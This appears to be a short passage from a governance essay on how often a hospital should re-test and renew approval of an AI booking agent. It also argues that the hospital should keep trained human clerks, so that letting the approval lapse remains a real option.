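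Nobody has good evidence on how long a test result for an AI agent stays valid, so three months is a guess. GAO's experts said that grades of technology readiness stay valid for one to six months, but they were not thinking of systems that rewrite their own notes every day. The hospital can improve on the guess by recording how much the results change between tests. If two renewals in a row show no difference, it could reasonably wait longer before the next one.

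Renewal can become a formality, especially once the hospital depends on the agent. If the hospital has moved all its booking clerks to other jobs, letting the approval lapse would leave nobody to make appointments, so managers will extend the deadline regardless of the test results. The hospital therefore has to keep enough trained clerks to take over, and occasionally have them do a day's bookings by hand to check that they still can.
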